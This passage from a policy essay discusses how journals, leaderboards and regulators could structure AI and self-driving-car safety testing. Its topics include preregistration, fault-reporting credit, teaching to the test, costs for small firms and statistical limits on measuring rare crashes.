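In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. AI journals could likewise require researchers to register their tests in advance if a paper claims one model is safer than another. They could also accept a paper based on its test plan, before anyone knows the results, so that a failed test is as publishable as a successful one. But companies can announce a model on their own websites, so these policies would mainly affect researchers who need publications for their careers.

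Leaderboards have more influence over companies because a high rank helps them sell products. A leaderboard could list every variant that a developer submitted, publish separate scores for easy and hard questions, and rank only models tested on both. A leaderboard that did this alone would risk losing developers to a less demanding rival, so several leaderboards would do better to adopt these rules together.

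Leaderboards and customers could also give developers credit for publishing faults. A developer might get points for each serious fault it reports, provided the report includes the conditions that produced the fault, the fix and the retest result. If every fault earned points, companies would publish many trivial ones, so the credit should depend on severity. It should also be small enough that nobody gains by leaving faults in a product to report later.

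### Teaching to the test, small firms and public roads

Any fixed test encourages developers to prepare for that test and nothing else, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side of their cars. Drawing new cases at random reduces the problem but makes it harder to compare results between years. Testing the same model on the old and new cases would show how much of a change in score comes from the test.

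Hard tests may also favour large companies. A $2 million test programme would take 0.2% of revenue at a firm with $1 billion in sales, but 20% at a firm with $10 million. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. The EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help. Exempting small firms altogether would be risky, because they can also build dangerous models. Shared test facilities seem better, since each firm would pay only for its own runs and all would face the same conditions.

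No facility can make rare disasters easy to measure. By the 3/n formula, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. Lin and colleagues likewise write that showing differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Requiring this before launch would exclude every new company. For severe outcomes, regulators have to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking and minor crashes, and keep collecting data after launch.

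The scoring rule could be dangerous on public roads. A company with no tests in snow gets the worst possible limit for snow, which gives it a reason to send cars into a blizzard before they are ready. The regulator can remove that reason by accepting results from a closed track and adjusting them for the easier conditions. If a car passed 300 independent snow tests on a track, its limit would be 0.01, and the regulator might double it to 0.02. The factor of two is a guess, which the regulator should replace once it can compare track and road results. The company would get nearly all of the possible improvement in its score before it drove near a pedestrian in snow.
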